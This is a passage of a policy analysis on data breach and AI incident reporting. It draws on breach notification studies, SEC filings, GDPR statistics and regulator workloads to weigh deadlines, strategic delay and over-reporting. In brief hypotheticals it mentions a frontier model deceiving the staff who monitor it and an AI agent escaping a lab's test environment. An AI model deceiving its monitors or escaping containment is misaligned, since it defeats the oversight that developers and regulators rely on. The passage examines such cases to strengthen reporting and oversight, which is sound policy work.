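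Bisogni and colleagues also found that insider theft and lost devices or paper records each made up a larger share of breaches in the medical sector than in other sectors. Both kinds took longer on average to report than accidental disclosures. Insider cases were the slowest, averaging 45 days compared with 33 for accidental disclosures. Some hospitals may therefore have been late because their cases were harder. The 15-day bands are also too wide to show whether many letters were sent on day 59 or 60.

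Bisogni and colleagues' statistical model gives less support for deadlines. Including the sector, the state or the cause of the breach did not improve its predictions of how long a company would take to notify customers. They concluded that no provision of the four states' laws made notices faster, including Vermont's 45-day limit. The conclusion is plausible but rests on only four states, and a company with customers in several of them may well send all its letters together. Vermont's deadline could then speed up letters to Californians too, and a comparison between the two states would show no effect.

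### Ordinary causes of delay

Investigations are slow partly because many organisations have nobody to do them. Washington's attorney general notes that a breached organisation without its own security team has to bring in outsiders to analyse and contain the breach, and that first notices are often incomplete because new facts emerge months later. Bisogni's figures fit this, with companies taking 12 days longer on average to send letters about insiders. An employee who has been stealing records will not explain what happened, whereas one who emails a file to the wrong address usually can the same day.

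A slow forensic investigation is a better excuse for a late full account than for a late first notice. The NHS's *Notified Incidents Reports 2024* (2025), which lists incidents that English health bodies reported to the ICO, notes that staff typically file within 72 hours and before a full investigation. Slow forensics is a better excuse when American companies are late sending letters to customers, because they first have to work out whose data they lost and where those people live.

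Washington also lets a business delay its notice if a law enforcement agency decides that notice would impede a criminal investigation, according to the state Attorney General's Office. California requires the notice to state whether a law enforcement investigation delayed it, so readers can set those cases aside. Washington's other exception is harder to check. It allows any delay due to measures "necessary to determine the scope of the breach" and to restore the system, so a company can still argue after day 30 that it is within the law.

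Suppliers add delays, as when Twitter's bug report reached the Dublin company late, though nobody seems to have planned that. Notifying customers in several states can also cause delay because the company must comply with several statutes. Bisogni and colleagues estimated that the time from breach to notification letter was 30% longer for multistate breaches, but the margin of error includes no difference.

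The lateness figures cannot separate these causes from strategy, because a company that is stalling and one that is waiting for its investigators can report equally late. To tell them apart, a study needs evidence that would point to stalling rather than slowness. One option is to check whether companies report more often on busy news days, since forensic investigators have no reason to finish more often on those days. Another is to look for cases where a company knew about an attack and stayed silent until somebody else found out.

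### Waiting for a busy news day

In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) studied breach announcements in the United States from 2008 to 2018 and used the Wall Street Journal to measure "news pressure", or how busy the business press was each day. On a day of average news pressure, the median company lost an estimated $347 million in market value after announcing a breach. When news pressure was one standard deviation higher, the loss was $85 million, about three quarters less.

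The smaller loss is good evidence that a company can gain by announcing on a busy day. By itself, it does not show that companies wait for one, because some would announce on busy days by chance. To show intent, researchers have to find that companies announce on busy days more often than expected by chance, after accounting for weekdays and the earnings season. Foerderer and Schuetz conclude only that strategic timing "might explain" why earlier studies disagreed about how markets react to breaches. If companies do save their worst breaches for busy days, the true benefit is larger than the estimate, because those breaches would otherwise have caused the largest losses.

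In TUM School of Management's (2022) account of the study, Foerderer says that a longer deadline lets companies plan their announcements more strategically. A company with 30 days to report has about 20 trading days to choose from. The SEC's four-day rule leaves hardly any choice, unless the company also times its decision that the incident is material.

Companies can manage the news of a breach without reporting it late, by releasing good news on the same day. *Strategic News Bundling and Privacy Breach Disclosures*, a study of breaches from 2005 to 2014, found that a company's share price fell by 0.27% on average after news of a breach. Each positive news report that the company released that day beyond its usual number was associated with a return 0.47 percentage points higher, more than enough to offset the average loss. A company could do this on the first day of a 30-day reporting period,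 and a regulator who looked only at the number of days taken would judge its reporting to be excellent.

### Attacks that companies kept to themselves

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, studied whether companies disclosed attacks, not how quickly. They compared attacks that listed American companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that the companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. They classed an attack as withheld only if the company had clearly learned of it first, which excludes companies that were late because they had not noticed the intruder.

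Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack that a company had withheld, compared with 0.7% for a disclosed attack. Among companies that had kept quiet for at least 14 days, the fall was 4.8%. The researchers interpret the gap between withheld and disclosed attacks as a sign that managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones.

Amir and colleagues argue that investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether a company has had no attack or is hiding one, so silence hurts the company less than bad news would. As investors grow more suspicious, silence hurts the company more and managers disclose more. Amir and colleagues estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already put its likelihood at about 40%.

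The study addresses innocent explanations for delay better than a count of late reports could. It found no withheld case in which an enforcement agency had asked the company to stay silent, and the stronger result after 14 days makes it harder to attribute the delay to a few days of forensic work. However, part of the 3.6% could be punishment for hiding the attack rather than a result of the attack's severity. The study tried to correct for this by using each company's state of incorporation, which affects how much it must disclose, to predict withholding. The sample also excludes attacks that companies hid successfully. If severe attacks are harder to hide, the withheld attacks that came to light will be more severe on average than those that never did, and managers may also be hiding many small attacks.

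In later work on insider trading, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant trading by managers when the company withheld an attack. Managers were less likely to trade before disclosure when state law clearly required them to report, and more likely to when the threshold for disclosure depended on their own judgment. This is the hardest of these results to explain by slow investigation, because a manager who trades on an attack knows enough about it to act, even if the forensic work is unfinished. The trading does not prove that the company delayed *so that* managers could trade, since they may have taken advantage of a delay that had another cause.

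Both studies predate the SEC's 2023 rule, so they describe companies with more freedom to stay silent than listed companies have now. Amir and colleagues suggested that regulators consider tighter disclosure requirements, but Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg later found that such requirements can backfire (*The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, 2024).

Like the identity theft study, theirs relied on states having adopted their laws in different years. They measured the risk that a company's share price would crash. Finance researchers often treat this risk as a sign that managers have been withholding bad news, which then comes out all at once. The risk rose after a state adopted a breach law, and rose more at companies whose managers had a greater incentive or ability to withhold information. The researchers think managers withheld bad news because they feared the market would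 overreact to a compulsory breach announcement.

The staggered timing of the laws controls fairly well for nationwide trends, but share price crashes are a very indirect measure of late breach reporting. Mandatory breach announcements could directly cause some sudden price falls even if managers withheld nothing. The larger effect at companies with more to gain from withholding bad news makes the researchers' explanation more likely, but they did not observe managers withholding reports. The study also does not show that the laws led companies to conceal more breaches, since a company could disclose a breach on time and delay a poor sales forecast to keep the two from coming out together.

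### What an AI lab could gain by waiting

Most of this evidence concerns public announcements by listed companies. An AI incident report goes confidentially to an agency, so a lab has no reason to send it on a busy news day, and the share price will not react unless somebody leaks it. OpenAI and Anthropic also spent years as private companies with no listed shares, though Google's parent has been listed since 2004. The dollar figures from the stock market studies therefore do not apply to AI incident reports, but the finding that managers use their discretion over disclosure when they have something to gain probably does. An AI lab may gain from waiting in several ways.

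Suppose a lab discovers on 1 June that its newest model has deceived the staff who monitor it, and that it plans to release the model on 10 June. Under California's law, the report is due on 16 June, so the lab can release the model before reporting and still meet the deadline. In New York, once the RAISE Act is in force, the report would be due on 4 June. An official who reads it then could at least telephone the lab with questions before the release. The longer limit helps a lab most in the weeks before a release, when it is busiest and least wants to stop.

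A shorter limit does not remove the motive, since the lab could still argue that the clock started later, as in the warehouse example.

A private lab faces a similar problem when it raises money. An investor may ask whether the lab has had any serious safety incidents. The investor would not see the confidential report, but a lab that has told the state it had a "critical safety incident" can hardly tell an investor that it had none. If the lab finishes classifying the incident a week after the deal closes, it avoids the question. The same problem arises when employees sell some of their shares, and senior staff could then have a personal interest in the date of the classification, as the managers of listed companies did.

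A lab facing a trial or a settlement might also prefer to wait until the case is over to report, because a claimant's lawyer would want the developer's own explanation of why the event was a critical safety incident. The report's exemption from California's public records act does not by itself stop a court from ordering the lab to give the claimant its copy. The breach lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed avoided written reports for much the same reason.

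Pending legislation gives AI developers a motive for delay that few breached companies have had. A single data breach, such as a hospital's lost laptop, seldom changes a vote, but a single AI incident could because there are only a handful of frontier developers. California allows its Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the legislature and the governor, and a lab that discovers an incident in the last two weeks of a legislative session could lawfully report it after the final vote. A lab could also affect the office's yearly public summary by waiting until early January to report an incident discovered in late December.

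These motives are inferences from the labs' incentives and may be weak in practice. The UK figures suggest that many late AI reports will have ordinary causes, such as a cloud provider that was slow to send its logs or a disagreement among safety staff about what a model's behaviour meant. In the insider trading study, managers exploited delay more when the threshold was a matter of judgment. This suggests that strategic delay is more likely under a threshold such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", which leaves much more to judgment than a count of stolen records.

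Late AI incident reports will also be difficult to detect. Bisogni could measure delay in breach notification because four attorneys general published the notification letters, many of which gave a discovery date. Amir and colleagues could study withheld attacks because outsiders eventually discovered them. California's AI incident reports are confidential, and the form includes the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it, although the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. An official who receives a report dated 10 June about an event on 1 May cannot tell from those dates whether the developer was 25 days late or had learned of the event that morning.

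## Reporting too much to be safe

Many organisations that report late are waiting until they know more about an event. Others report before they know whether the law requires it, because reporting seems safer than staying silent. This defensive over-reporting gives regulators many reports of minor events, but they may still not hear about serious ones.

### When it pays to file in doubt

Suppose a hospital cannot tell whether a breach is above the reporting threshold. Let p be the chance that it is, q the chance that a regulator would discover and punish the hospital's silence, and F the penalty. Silence then costs the hospital p × q × F on average. Filing costs C, which includes staff and lawyers' time and any trouble the report brings, such as an inspection of the hospital's security. The hospital is better off filing when

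p × q × F > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (q × F)

The right-hand side of the second version is the cut-off. If the penalty is €500,000, the chance of punishment 20% and the cost of filing €5,000, the cut-off is €5,000 ÷ (20% × €500,000), or 5%. The hospital would therefore file even if it were 94% sure that the law did not require a report. Doubling the penalty to €1 million halves the cut-off to 2.5%.

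A shorter deadline also leads to more reporting. Suppose a breach has a 10% chance of being reportable and an investigation will settle the question in ten days. With a 15-day limit, the hospital can wait for the answer and file only if it has to, at an average cost of €500. With a 72-hour limit, it must decide on day 3. Filing costs €5,000, while not filing costs 10% × 20% × €500,000 = €10,000 on average, so it files. Ten such breaches would produce about one report under the long limit and ten under the short one. In effect, the shorter limit lowers the cut-off for filing from near certainty to 5%. Staged reporting can lower it further, since a brief first notice costs less than a full report.

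Nieuwesteeg and Faure (2018), in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation*, applied the economics of deterrence to the GDPR just before it took effect. The maximum fine for failing to report a breach is €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher. They argued that a fine this high and a low chance of detection could together cause both over-reporting and under-reporting. Organisations that overestimate the chance of detection and are unsure where the threshold lies will report harmless breaches to be "on the safe side". Those that think detection is unlikely will stay silent, since people facing a loss are often willing to gamble.

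Nieuwesteeg and Faure calculated how low the chance of detecting an unreported breach through random audits could be in the Netherlands. The Dutch regulator had the equivalent of 72.5 full-time staff in 2017. If a quarter of them worked only on auditing breach reporting, at 20 audits each a year, they would reach about 360 of the country's 132,000 organisations, or 0.27%. They give this as the chance of detection, but they also assume that an audit finds only half of the hidden breaches, which would put the chance nearer 0.14%. Raising the chance of detection to 10% would take 1,320 auditors and about €132 million a year.

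The table shows how the hospital's cut-off changes with each of these quantities. Apart from the 0.14%, the figures are invented.

| Situation | q | F | C | Cut-off for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | €500,000 | €5,000 | 5% |
| Double the penalty | 20% | €1 million | €5,000 | 2.5% |
| Brief first notice | 20% | €500,000 | €2,000 | 2% |
| Report would expose poor security | 20% | €500,000 | €150,000 | 150%, so it never files |
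| Random audits are the only threat | 0.14% | €500,000 | €5,000 | Over 700%, so it never files |

In the last case, the hospital would gain by reporting a breach it *knew* was reportable only if the penalty exceeded about €3.6 million.

Real organisations report more than that row implies. Customers, journalists and security researchers also discover breaches, which raises q well above what audits alone would. Nieuwesteeg and Faure add that organisations in the Netherlands and the United States reported breaches even without enforcement, perhaps because many people want to obey the law. The inequality is therefore better for predicting whether a rule change will increase or reduce reporting than for predicting how many reports a regulator will receive.

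### High volumes and missing reports in Europe

The best early evidence of over-reporting comes from the UK. In *CBI Cyber Security*, a speech given less than four months after the GDPR took effect, the ICO's deputy commissioner said that the regulator's breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week (Dipple-Johnstone, 2018). In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach was below the reporting threshold. These figures count calls rather than filed reports, and many of these callers presumably never filed. The calls are good evidence that organisations found the threshold confusing and that a short conversation could resolve the confusion.

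Dipple-Johnstone also described over-reporting by organisations that wanted to appear transparent, wanted to manage what they saw as their own risk, or believed they had to report everything. He expected the problem to ease as they got used to the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the ICO was also receiving reports from organisations that did not yet know whether a breach had occurred. Later that year, Laura Gillespie, a data protection lawyer at the firm, linked over-reporting to the limited time for assessing the risk, which is consistent with the inequality.

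UK organisations reported 13,840 breaches in 2018/19, more than four times as many as the year before, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Most organisations had no general duty to report before May 2018, so the increase is mainly a sign that the duty worked. It does not show how many of the new reports were unnecessary.

The number of breach reports across Europe has kept growing. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts the average at 443 a day in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 160,000 a year, up 22% from 363 a day the year before. The firm is not sure why, but suggests more cyberattacks, more media attention, and newer laws such as NIS2 and DORA that have made companies think about reporting.

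The differences between countries are much larger than the growth.

| Country | Reports in the year to 27 January 2026 | Reports per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 39,773 | 223.8 |
| Denmark | 9,982 | 167.1 |
| Ireland | 5,906 | 112.9 |
| Germany | 34,467 | 41.0 |
| UK | 10,603 | 15.5 |
| France | 9,335 | 13.7 |
| Belgium | 1,218 | 10.2 |
| Italy | 2,465 | 4.0 |
| Romania | 249 | 1.4 |

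Dutch organisations report 163 times as many breaches per head as Romanian ones and 22 times as many as Belgian ones. Some of the variation could reflect how much business people do online, and DLA Piper had to extrapolate from part of the year for several countries, including the Netherlands, Belgium and Italy. But neither explains much of the gap between the Netherlands and Belgium, which are rich neighbours under the same regulation. Belgian organisations probably don't lose data so much less often. Either the Dutch report many breaches that they don't have to, or the Belgians fail to report many that they should, and probably both are true to some extent.

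The Netherlands introduced a national reporting duty early, in 2016. When the Dutch regulator announced that it had received 27,000 reports in 2019, the law professor Bart Custers argued that the duty was failing, according to Leiden University's *Bart Custers on notification obligation data leaks* (2020). Lawmakers had hoped that organisations would improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of reporting a breach, so he took a steep rise in reports as a bad sign. It could be, but reports would also rise if organisations had simply become better at noticing breaches and more willing to report them.

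Regulators can receive a high volume of reports while many breaches go unreported, because the consequences of filing vary so much. A clinic that emailed one letter to the wrong patient loses almost nothing by reporting it. If the clinic left its whole database open for a year, a report could bring an inspection, a fine for poor security and a lawsuit, so C may be larger than any likely penalty for silence. By the inequality, the clinic then does better to report the trivial event and hide the serious one. Organisations also differ, since a bank with thousands of employees and a compliance department has many people who might reveal a concealed breach, whereas a five-person shop may never have heard of Article 33.

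Suppose a country has 1,000 reportable breaches in a year and 9,000 minor ones. If organisations report 30% of the reportable breaches and 10% of the minor ones, the regulator receives 300 necessary reports and 900 unnecessary ones. The total of 1,200 is higher than the number of breaches that needed reporting, yet 700 of those went unreported. A regulator that looked only at the reports it received would conclude that organisations were over-reporting, but raising the threshold would not bring in the missing 700.

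### Early filings under the SEC rule

American listed companies have more reason to hold back, because their filings are public and can lower their share price. Many still filed early when the SEC's cyber incident rule took effect on 18 December 2023. The rule added Item 1.05, for material incidents, to Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events. Companies can voluntarily report other events under Item 8.01.

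By 15 March 2024, ten companies had filed under the new rule, and seven of them were unsure whether their incident was material, according to Bloomberg Law's *Companies Take Conservative Approach to New SEC Rules*. The law firm Weil counted 17 companies by late May, only two of which said the incident was material or that they expected a material impact.

The timing of the filings also suggests caution. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the rule's first year, found a median of 4.5 business days between detecting an incident and filing. Nearly half of the companies filed within four business days of detection, although the four-day limit starts only when a company decides that the incident is material. One likely reason is that 65% of the companies disclosed a disruption to their operations. Customers notice such disruptions, so silence would have been risky. Some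 companies may just have misread the rule. According to the law firm Hunton, some early filers conceded this possibility when SEC staff later asked why they had used Item 1.05.

On 21 May 2024, Gerding, the head of the SEC's corporate filings division, asked companies to use an item other than 1.05, such as 8.01, for incidents they had not found to be material. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024), he wrote that investors might otherwise confuse minor incidents with material ones. He stressed that he did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure. A company that used Item 8.01 would still have to decide whether the incident was material and, if it was, file again under Item 1.05.

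The statement had no legal force, but SEC staff followed it with 14 letters to companies that had used Item 1.05. One went to AT&T. The company had announced in July 2024 that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all of its customers, and that it had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances materially. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose, but the staff disagreed.

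Debevoise's counts show how quickly companies changed their behaviour:

| | Before the statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 (mandatory) | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies that identified a material impact in their first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 (voluntary) | 6 | 28 |

Companies kept disclosing incidents after the statement, with about 5 companies a month doing so across the two items, compared with about 4.5 before. Mandatory filings became more informative, because more than half identified a material impact, up from about one in eight. The numbers are small, but changes this large in both items are unlikely to be a coincidence.

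Companies have hardly used the mandatory item since. By 21 May 2026, 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, with five using both, according to ComplianceHub.wiki (2026), which reports Debevoise's updated figures. Debevoise had counted 26 companies under Item 1.05 by February 2025, so only about three more filed under it in the next fifteen months. Perhaps few incidents were material, but a company that has already announced an incident voluntarily may also feel less pressure to decide whether it is material. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

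### The proposal to raise Europe's threshold

The SEC's staff gave companies a separate place to report doubtful incidents, while the European Commission would rather they stop reporting most of them. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that it said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A small part of the package covers breach reporting. It would require companies to report only high-risk breaches and extend the deadline to 96 hours.

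According to DLA Piper, companies would also file through a single entry point run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass each report to every authority entitled to it. A bank hit by ransomware may currently have to report separately under the GDPR and DORA, using different forms and meeting different deadlines. The European Data Protection Board would draft a common form for breach reports and a list of examples of high-risk breaches.

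The entry point mainly makes filing easier, which by itself would encourage more reports. The higher threshold would reduce reports by making any given breach less likely to be reportable. A newsletter sent to the wrong list might have a 10% chance of posing a "risk" but only a 1% chance of posing a "high risk". A company that reports whenever the chance of meeting the threshold is above 5% would report it today but not under the proposal. The extra 24 hours should also let companies resolve a few doubtful cases before the deadline.

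DLA Piper thinks the higher threshold is understandable because supervisory authorities have been "inundated" and want to concentrate on serious incidents. The authorities supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion in February 2026, although they objected to other parts of the package.

Nieuwesteeg and Faure's analysis supports the opposite view. They favoured a high threshold for telling the public, because people who receive too many warnings stop reading them, and a low one for telling the regulator, where each report is a small burden. A low threshold also lets the regulator correct mistakes. If a company wrongly decides that a breach isn't serious enough to tell its customers, the regulator can order it to tell them, but only if the regulator knows about the breach. Under the proposal, a company that made this mistake would usually tell neither its customers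 nor the regulator.

Using the same threshold for both duties could also discourage companies from reporting. At present, a company can report a breach to the regulator while maintaining that its customers face no high risk. Under the proposal, reporting a breach would come close to admitting that the company must also tell its customers, unless an exception applies, such as strong encryption. A company with an embarrassing breach would then have another reason to classify it as minor. The proposal would probably reduce over-reporting but also deprive the regulator of some reports it would have wanted.

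The proposal is not yet law, so in December 2026 the 72-hour limit and the lower threshold remain in force. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and it includes a new approach to incident reporting, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text.

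### Whether AI regulators face a flood

Few companies are large enough to be frontier developers. If five of them each sent California ten doubtful reports a year, the state would receive fifty, about as many as the ICO receives in two days. California's definition is also narrow enough that developers clearly need not report most events. Precautionary reports are most likely for deception by a model, the vaguest of the four categories.

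The penalties also give developers less reason to over-report than the GDPR's do. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If a developer had a 20% chance of being punished for not reporting, filing would save it money only if the report cost less than $200,000, even if the event was certainly reportable. A report that delayed a major model's release by a week could cost far more.

However, a developer could lose more than the fine. Suppose that discovery of a concealed incident would also cost it $50 million in lost customers. The expected cost of silence about a reportable event is then 20% × $51 million, or $10.2 million. If filing costs $200,000, the cut-off is about 2%, and the developer would report almost anything doubtful. If filing would delay a release and so cost $5 million, the cut-off is 49%. The same developer might therefore over-report when no launch is near and under-report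 just before one.

AI regulators could plausibly still receive too many reports. It takes thousands of organisations to overwhelm a regulator with breach reports, but a single AI developer may run millions of agent sessions, and one fault could recur in many of them. If a language model screens the logs and drafts the reports, filing takes almost no effort, and a cautious legal department could decide to send everything the model flags. Members of the public can also report incidents to California. They don't pay lawyers and may not know how the law defines an incident, so they could easily send more reports than all the developers combined. A small office with few technical specialists might struggle with even fifty reports if it had to work out how a new model had behaved in each case.

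These problems are easier to solve than missing reports. Developers can group repeated events into one report, as the EU's Code of Practice already allows, and an office can sort public complaints separately. An unnecessary report takes up a few hours of an official's time, but if a developer doesn't report a model that deceived its monitors, the official may have no other way of learning about it. Under the state laws, underreporting is therefore both more likely and more harmful than overreporting.

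Article 73 of the EU AI Act will cover many more companies once the rules on high-risk systems apply, and its definition of a serious incident includes violations of fundamental rights. A company that sells hiring software may find it hard to tell whether a biased ranking of applicants is a reportable violation or an ordinary defect. If many companies face this vague threshold and a fixed deadline, national authorities could see over-reporting like that in the early years of the GDPR, including the large differences between countries.

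California's form has no place for a suspected incident, so even a modest number of precautionary reports could cause confusion. If developers filed 40 doubtful events and two clear ones in a year, the state's annual summary might show 42 critical safety incidents. Legislators could misread that total, much as Gerding feared investors would misread filings under Item 1.05. A separate category for suspected incidents would let developers report early without inflating the count.

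## What regulators did with the reports

Regulators close most breach reports after giving some advice. When the clinic in the earlier example files its report, an official checks that the form is complete and that the law covers the breach. The official then judges how serious and urgent the breach is (triage) and may ask questions, such as whether the clinic has told its patients. The regulator then closes the case or opens a formal inquiry. Usually only an inquiry leads to a published decision that names the organisation.

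### The UK, Ireland and the Netherlands

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) received 17,431 breach reports in the year to March 2026, up 40% from 12,412 the year before, according to its *Performance overview*. (DLA Piper gave a much lower figure, 10,603, for a year ending two months earlier, but the regulator's own count is the safer one to use.) The ICO closed 91% of the reports with informal advice and 7% with no further action, and formally investigated 2%, according to *The ICO at a turning point*, a commentary on the regulator's annual report by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

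The share of reports that leads to an investigation has been falling. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024-25*, noted that it had dropped from 6% to 3% in a year, and saw this as part of a trend away from adequate enforcement. But 3% of 12,412 reports is about 370 investigations, and 2% of 17,431 is about 350. The percentages are rounded, so the true numbers could differ more, but the ICO seems to investigate a fairly steady number of breaches however many are reported, which would make sense if staff time is the limit. According to Stephenson Harwood, the ICO thinks that investigations are the wrong measure and that what matters is changing behaviour and preventing harm. Informal advice might do that, but we can't tell whether it did from the number of files closed.

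The ICO also handles complaints from the public, which rose from 42,315 to 76,743 in the same year. The ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) shows 31,321 complaints open at the end of March 2026, with an average age of 124 days. The ICO responded to only 23% of complaints within 90 days, against a target of 80%. These figures show how quickly a regulator can fall behind when anyone can write to it, which matters for California because its AI reporting portal is open to the public. They don't measure how long breach reports wait.

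Ireland publishes more about what the reports contain. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 6,521 valid notifications, including some under separate rules for telecoms companies and law enforcement. Half the notifications concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person. The Commission judged that 55% of the breaches posed low or no identifiable risk. It had finished assessing 85% of the year's notifications by the end of December. It had 295 staff, or one for every 22 notifications, though most of the staff presumably work on other things.

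Formal decisions are rare in Ireland too. The Commission issued ten final decisions in 2025, and only two of them, on the University of Limerick and the City of Dublin Education and Training Board, found that an organisation had reported a breach late. It had 87 inquiries of all kinds open at the end of the year.

The education board's case shows that a report may achieve little even when the regulator reads it and knows what to do. The board, which runs Ireland's student grant service, reported finding malware on a web server that held the details of about 13,000 applicants, including health data. The Commission asked the board to tell the applicants, but it declined to do so until 16 December 2020, more than two years after it learned of the breach. The Commission issued its decision against the board in June 2025.

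Breach notifications in Ireland fell by 16% in 2025. The Commission thinks organisations may have become better at protecting data, or may have decided that more of their breaches were below the threshold. To find out, it has started checking whether organisations keep the internal register that Article 33 requires.

The Dutch regulator has had far more reports per employee. In 2020 it received about 24,000 with a staff of about 180, or roughly 130 each, and it argued that it needed about 470 people to do its job properly. Reports have since risen to almost 40,000 a year. A regulator with that many reports per employee can't investigate most of them, so the value of the system depends heavily on whether it chooses the right ones to investigate.

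### The US health department

The Office for Civil Rights, the part of the health department that enforces HIPAA, investigates every reported breach that affects 500 people or more. In 2022 it received 626 reports of that size and about 64,000 reports of smaller breaches. The smaller breaches accounted for 99% of the reports but less than 1% of the people affected, so the 500-person threshold let the office concentrate on the breaches that affected nearly all of those people.

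The department's inspector general examined the system in 2015 and found that the office was investigating all large breaches as required. In almost every closed case, the office had found that the organisation had violated at least one HIPAA standard. It did much worse with small breaches, which it did not enter in its case-tracking system, so it could not easily see when a hospital had reported ten of them. Thirty-nine per cent of its staff rarely or never checked whether an organisation under investigation had reported earlier breaches.

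In August 2016 the office told its regional branches to investigate more small breaches, but let them choose which ones. The branches were to consider whether an organisation had sent in several similar reports. The inspector general's finding is relevant to AI incidents because an official can see a pattern across one lab's reports only if somebody has stored them in searchable form.

Investigating every large breach takes a long time. In March 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross reported a breach affecting more than 10 million people, and the office settled the case in September 2020. The office's other work has also grown. Complaints of all kinds rose by 69% between 2017 and 2022.

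The department publishes breach reports much faster than it investigates them. Federal law requires it to post large breaches on a public website, which journalists call the "wall of shame". Each entry gives the organisation's name, the number of people affected, the type of breach and the date of the report. Anyone can see that a hospital has reported a breach while the investigation is still open. The list doesn't show whether the hospital was at fault, and hospitals have complained about that for years.

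### What the reports led to

California's attorney general has made more use of breach reports than most, without investigating many of them. The office posts the sample letters that companies must send it. In 2016 it analysed 657 breaches from the previous four years and concluded that many had exploited known weaknesses. It then named a published list of 20 security controls as the minimum for "reasonable security", which California law already required. After that, a company that ignored the list would have had trouble arguing that it did not know what the state expected.

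European regulators draw similar lessons on a smaller scale. The Dutch regulator counted 30% more reports of hacking, malware and phishing in 2020 than in 2019, and then urged organisations to require a second proof of identity at login. The Irish Data Protection Commission found that about a third of the 731 notifications from telecoms companies in 2025 involved phishing, and it plans to raise security measures with those companies in 2026. It also found that 151 of the 731 notifications had not been required.

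The best evidence that reports to officials reduce harm comes from a 2023 study by Kesari, summarised in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). State laws that required companies to report breaches to the attorney general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data even when the thief also took the key, and companies used the exemption to avoid disclosing breaches. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

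This partly fills the gap left by the older identity theft study, which mostly measured the effect of letters to individuals. But some attorneys general publish the reports they receive, so the effect may still come partly from publicity, which California's confidential AI reports will not have. Wei and Heim suggest that the duty to report may have deterred companies from unsafe practices. If so, the benefit came before any breach happened. A company that improves its security to avoid having to report a breach to the attorney general will do so whether the deadline is three days or thirty, so the study much more strongly supports a duty to report than a short deadline.

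### Whether an early report reduced harm

The argument for a 72-hour deadline is that an official who hears of a breach early can do something useful, such as warning other organisations or making the company tell its customers. Beyond a handful of cases, there is little direct evidence that this happens. The UK and Irish statistics count reports and outcomes but do not measure harm prevented, and Kesari's study did not compare fast reports with slow ones.

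New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also house the state's AI office, made one of the better uses of breach reports. Around the end of 2020, car insurers reported that thieves were using their instant-quote websites to harvest people's driving licence numbers. On 16 February 2021 the department published a warning to the industry that described the method and listed ways to stop it. The reports helped because other insurers ran the same kind of website and could fix it, but the public warning took about six weeks.

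After the attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, the Office for Civil Rights, by contrast, announced an investigation before it received a formal breach report. The company discovered the attack on 21 February 2024, when pharmacies and hospitals across the country could no longer get claims paid. The office knew about the attack from the news and announced its investigation on 13 March. The company's formal report arrived on 19 July and gave the number of people affected as 500, a placeholder for a figure that later grew to about 190 million.

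The table compares these cases with the others in this section.

| What the regulator did | Case | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an investigation | Change Healthcare | Three weeks from discovery, four months *before* the report |
| Warned an industry | New York car insurers | About six weeks from the first reports |
| Got the organisation to tell people | Dublin education board | More than two years from awareness |
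| Set a security standard | California attorney general | Up to four years from the earliest breaches |
| Settled the case | Premera | Five and a half years from the report |

The insurers are the only case where it is easy to see how a report on day 3 rather than day 15 could have made much difference. The table probably makes regulators look slower than they are, because an official who phones a clinic and persuades it to shut down a server the same afternoon leaves nothing to cite. Still, if quick interventions were common and effective, regulators would have good reason to publicise them when asking for funding.

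Early information can reduce harm when the right body receives it. On 13 December 2020, the security company FireEye announced that hackers had broken into its own and its customers' networks through an update to a widely used program from SolarWinds. The same day, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the program. No reporting deadline prompted the announcement. The announcement helped because many others faced the same threat, FireEye had described it in enough detail for them to act, and CISA had the expertise to understand the description and the power to give the order.

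Some AI incidents would meet the first condition better than an ordinary breach does. A hospital's misdirected letter doesn't threaten other organizations, but if an AI agent finds a way out of one lab's test environment, a rival lab using similar software may have the same vulnerability. Stolen model weights are harder to use if cloud providers know to look for them. Fast reporting could therefore be more useful for AI incidents than it has been for breaches, provided that the recipients can understand the reports and act on them.

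### The bodies that receive AI reports

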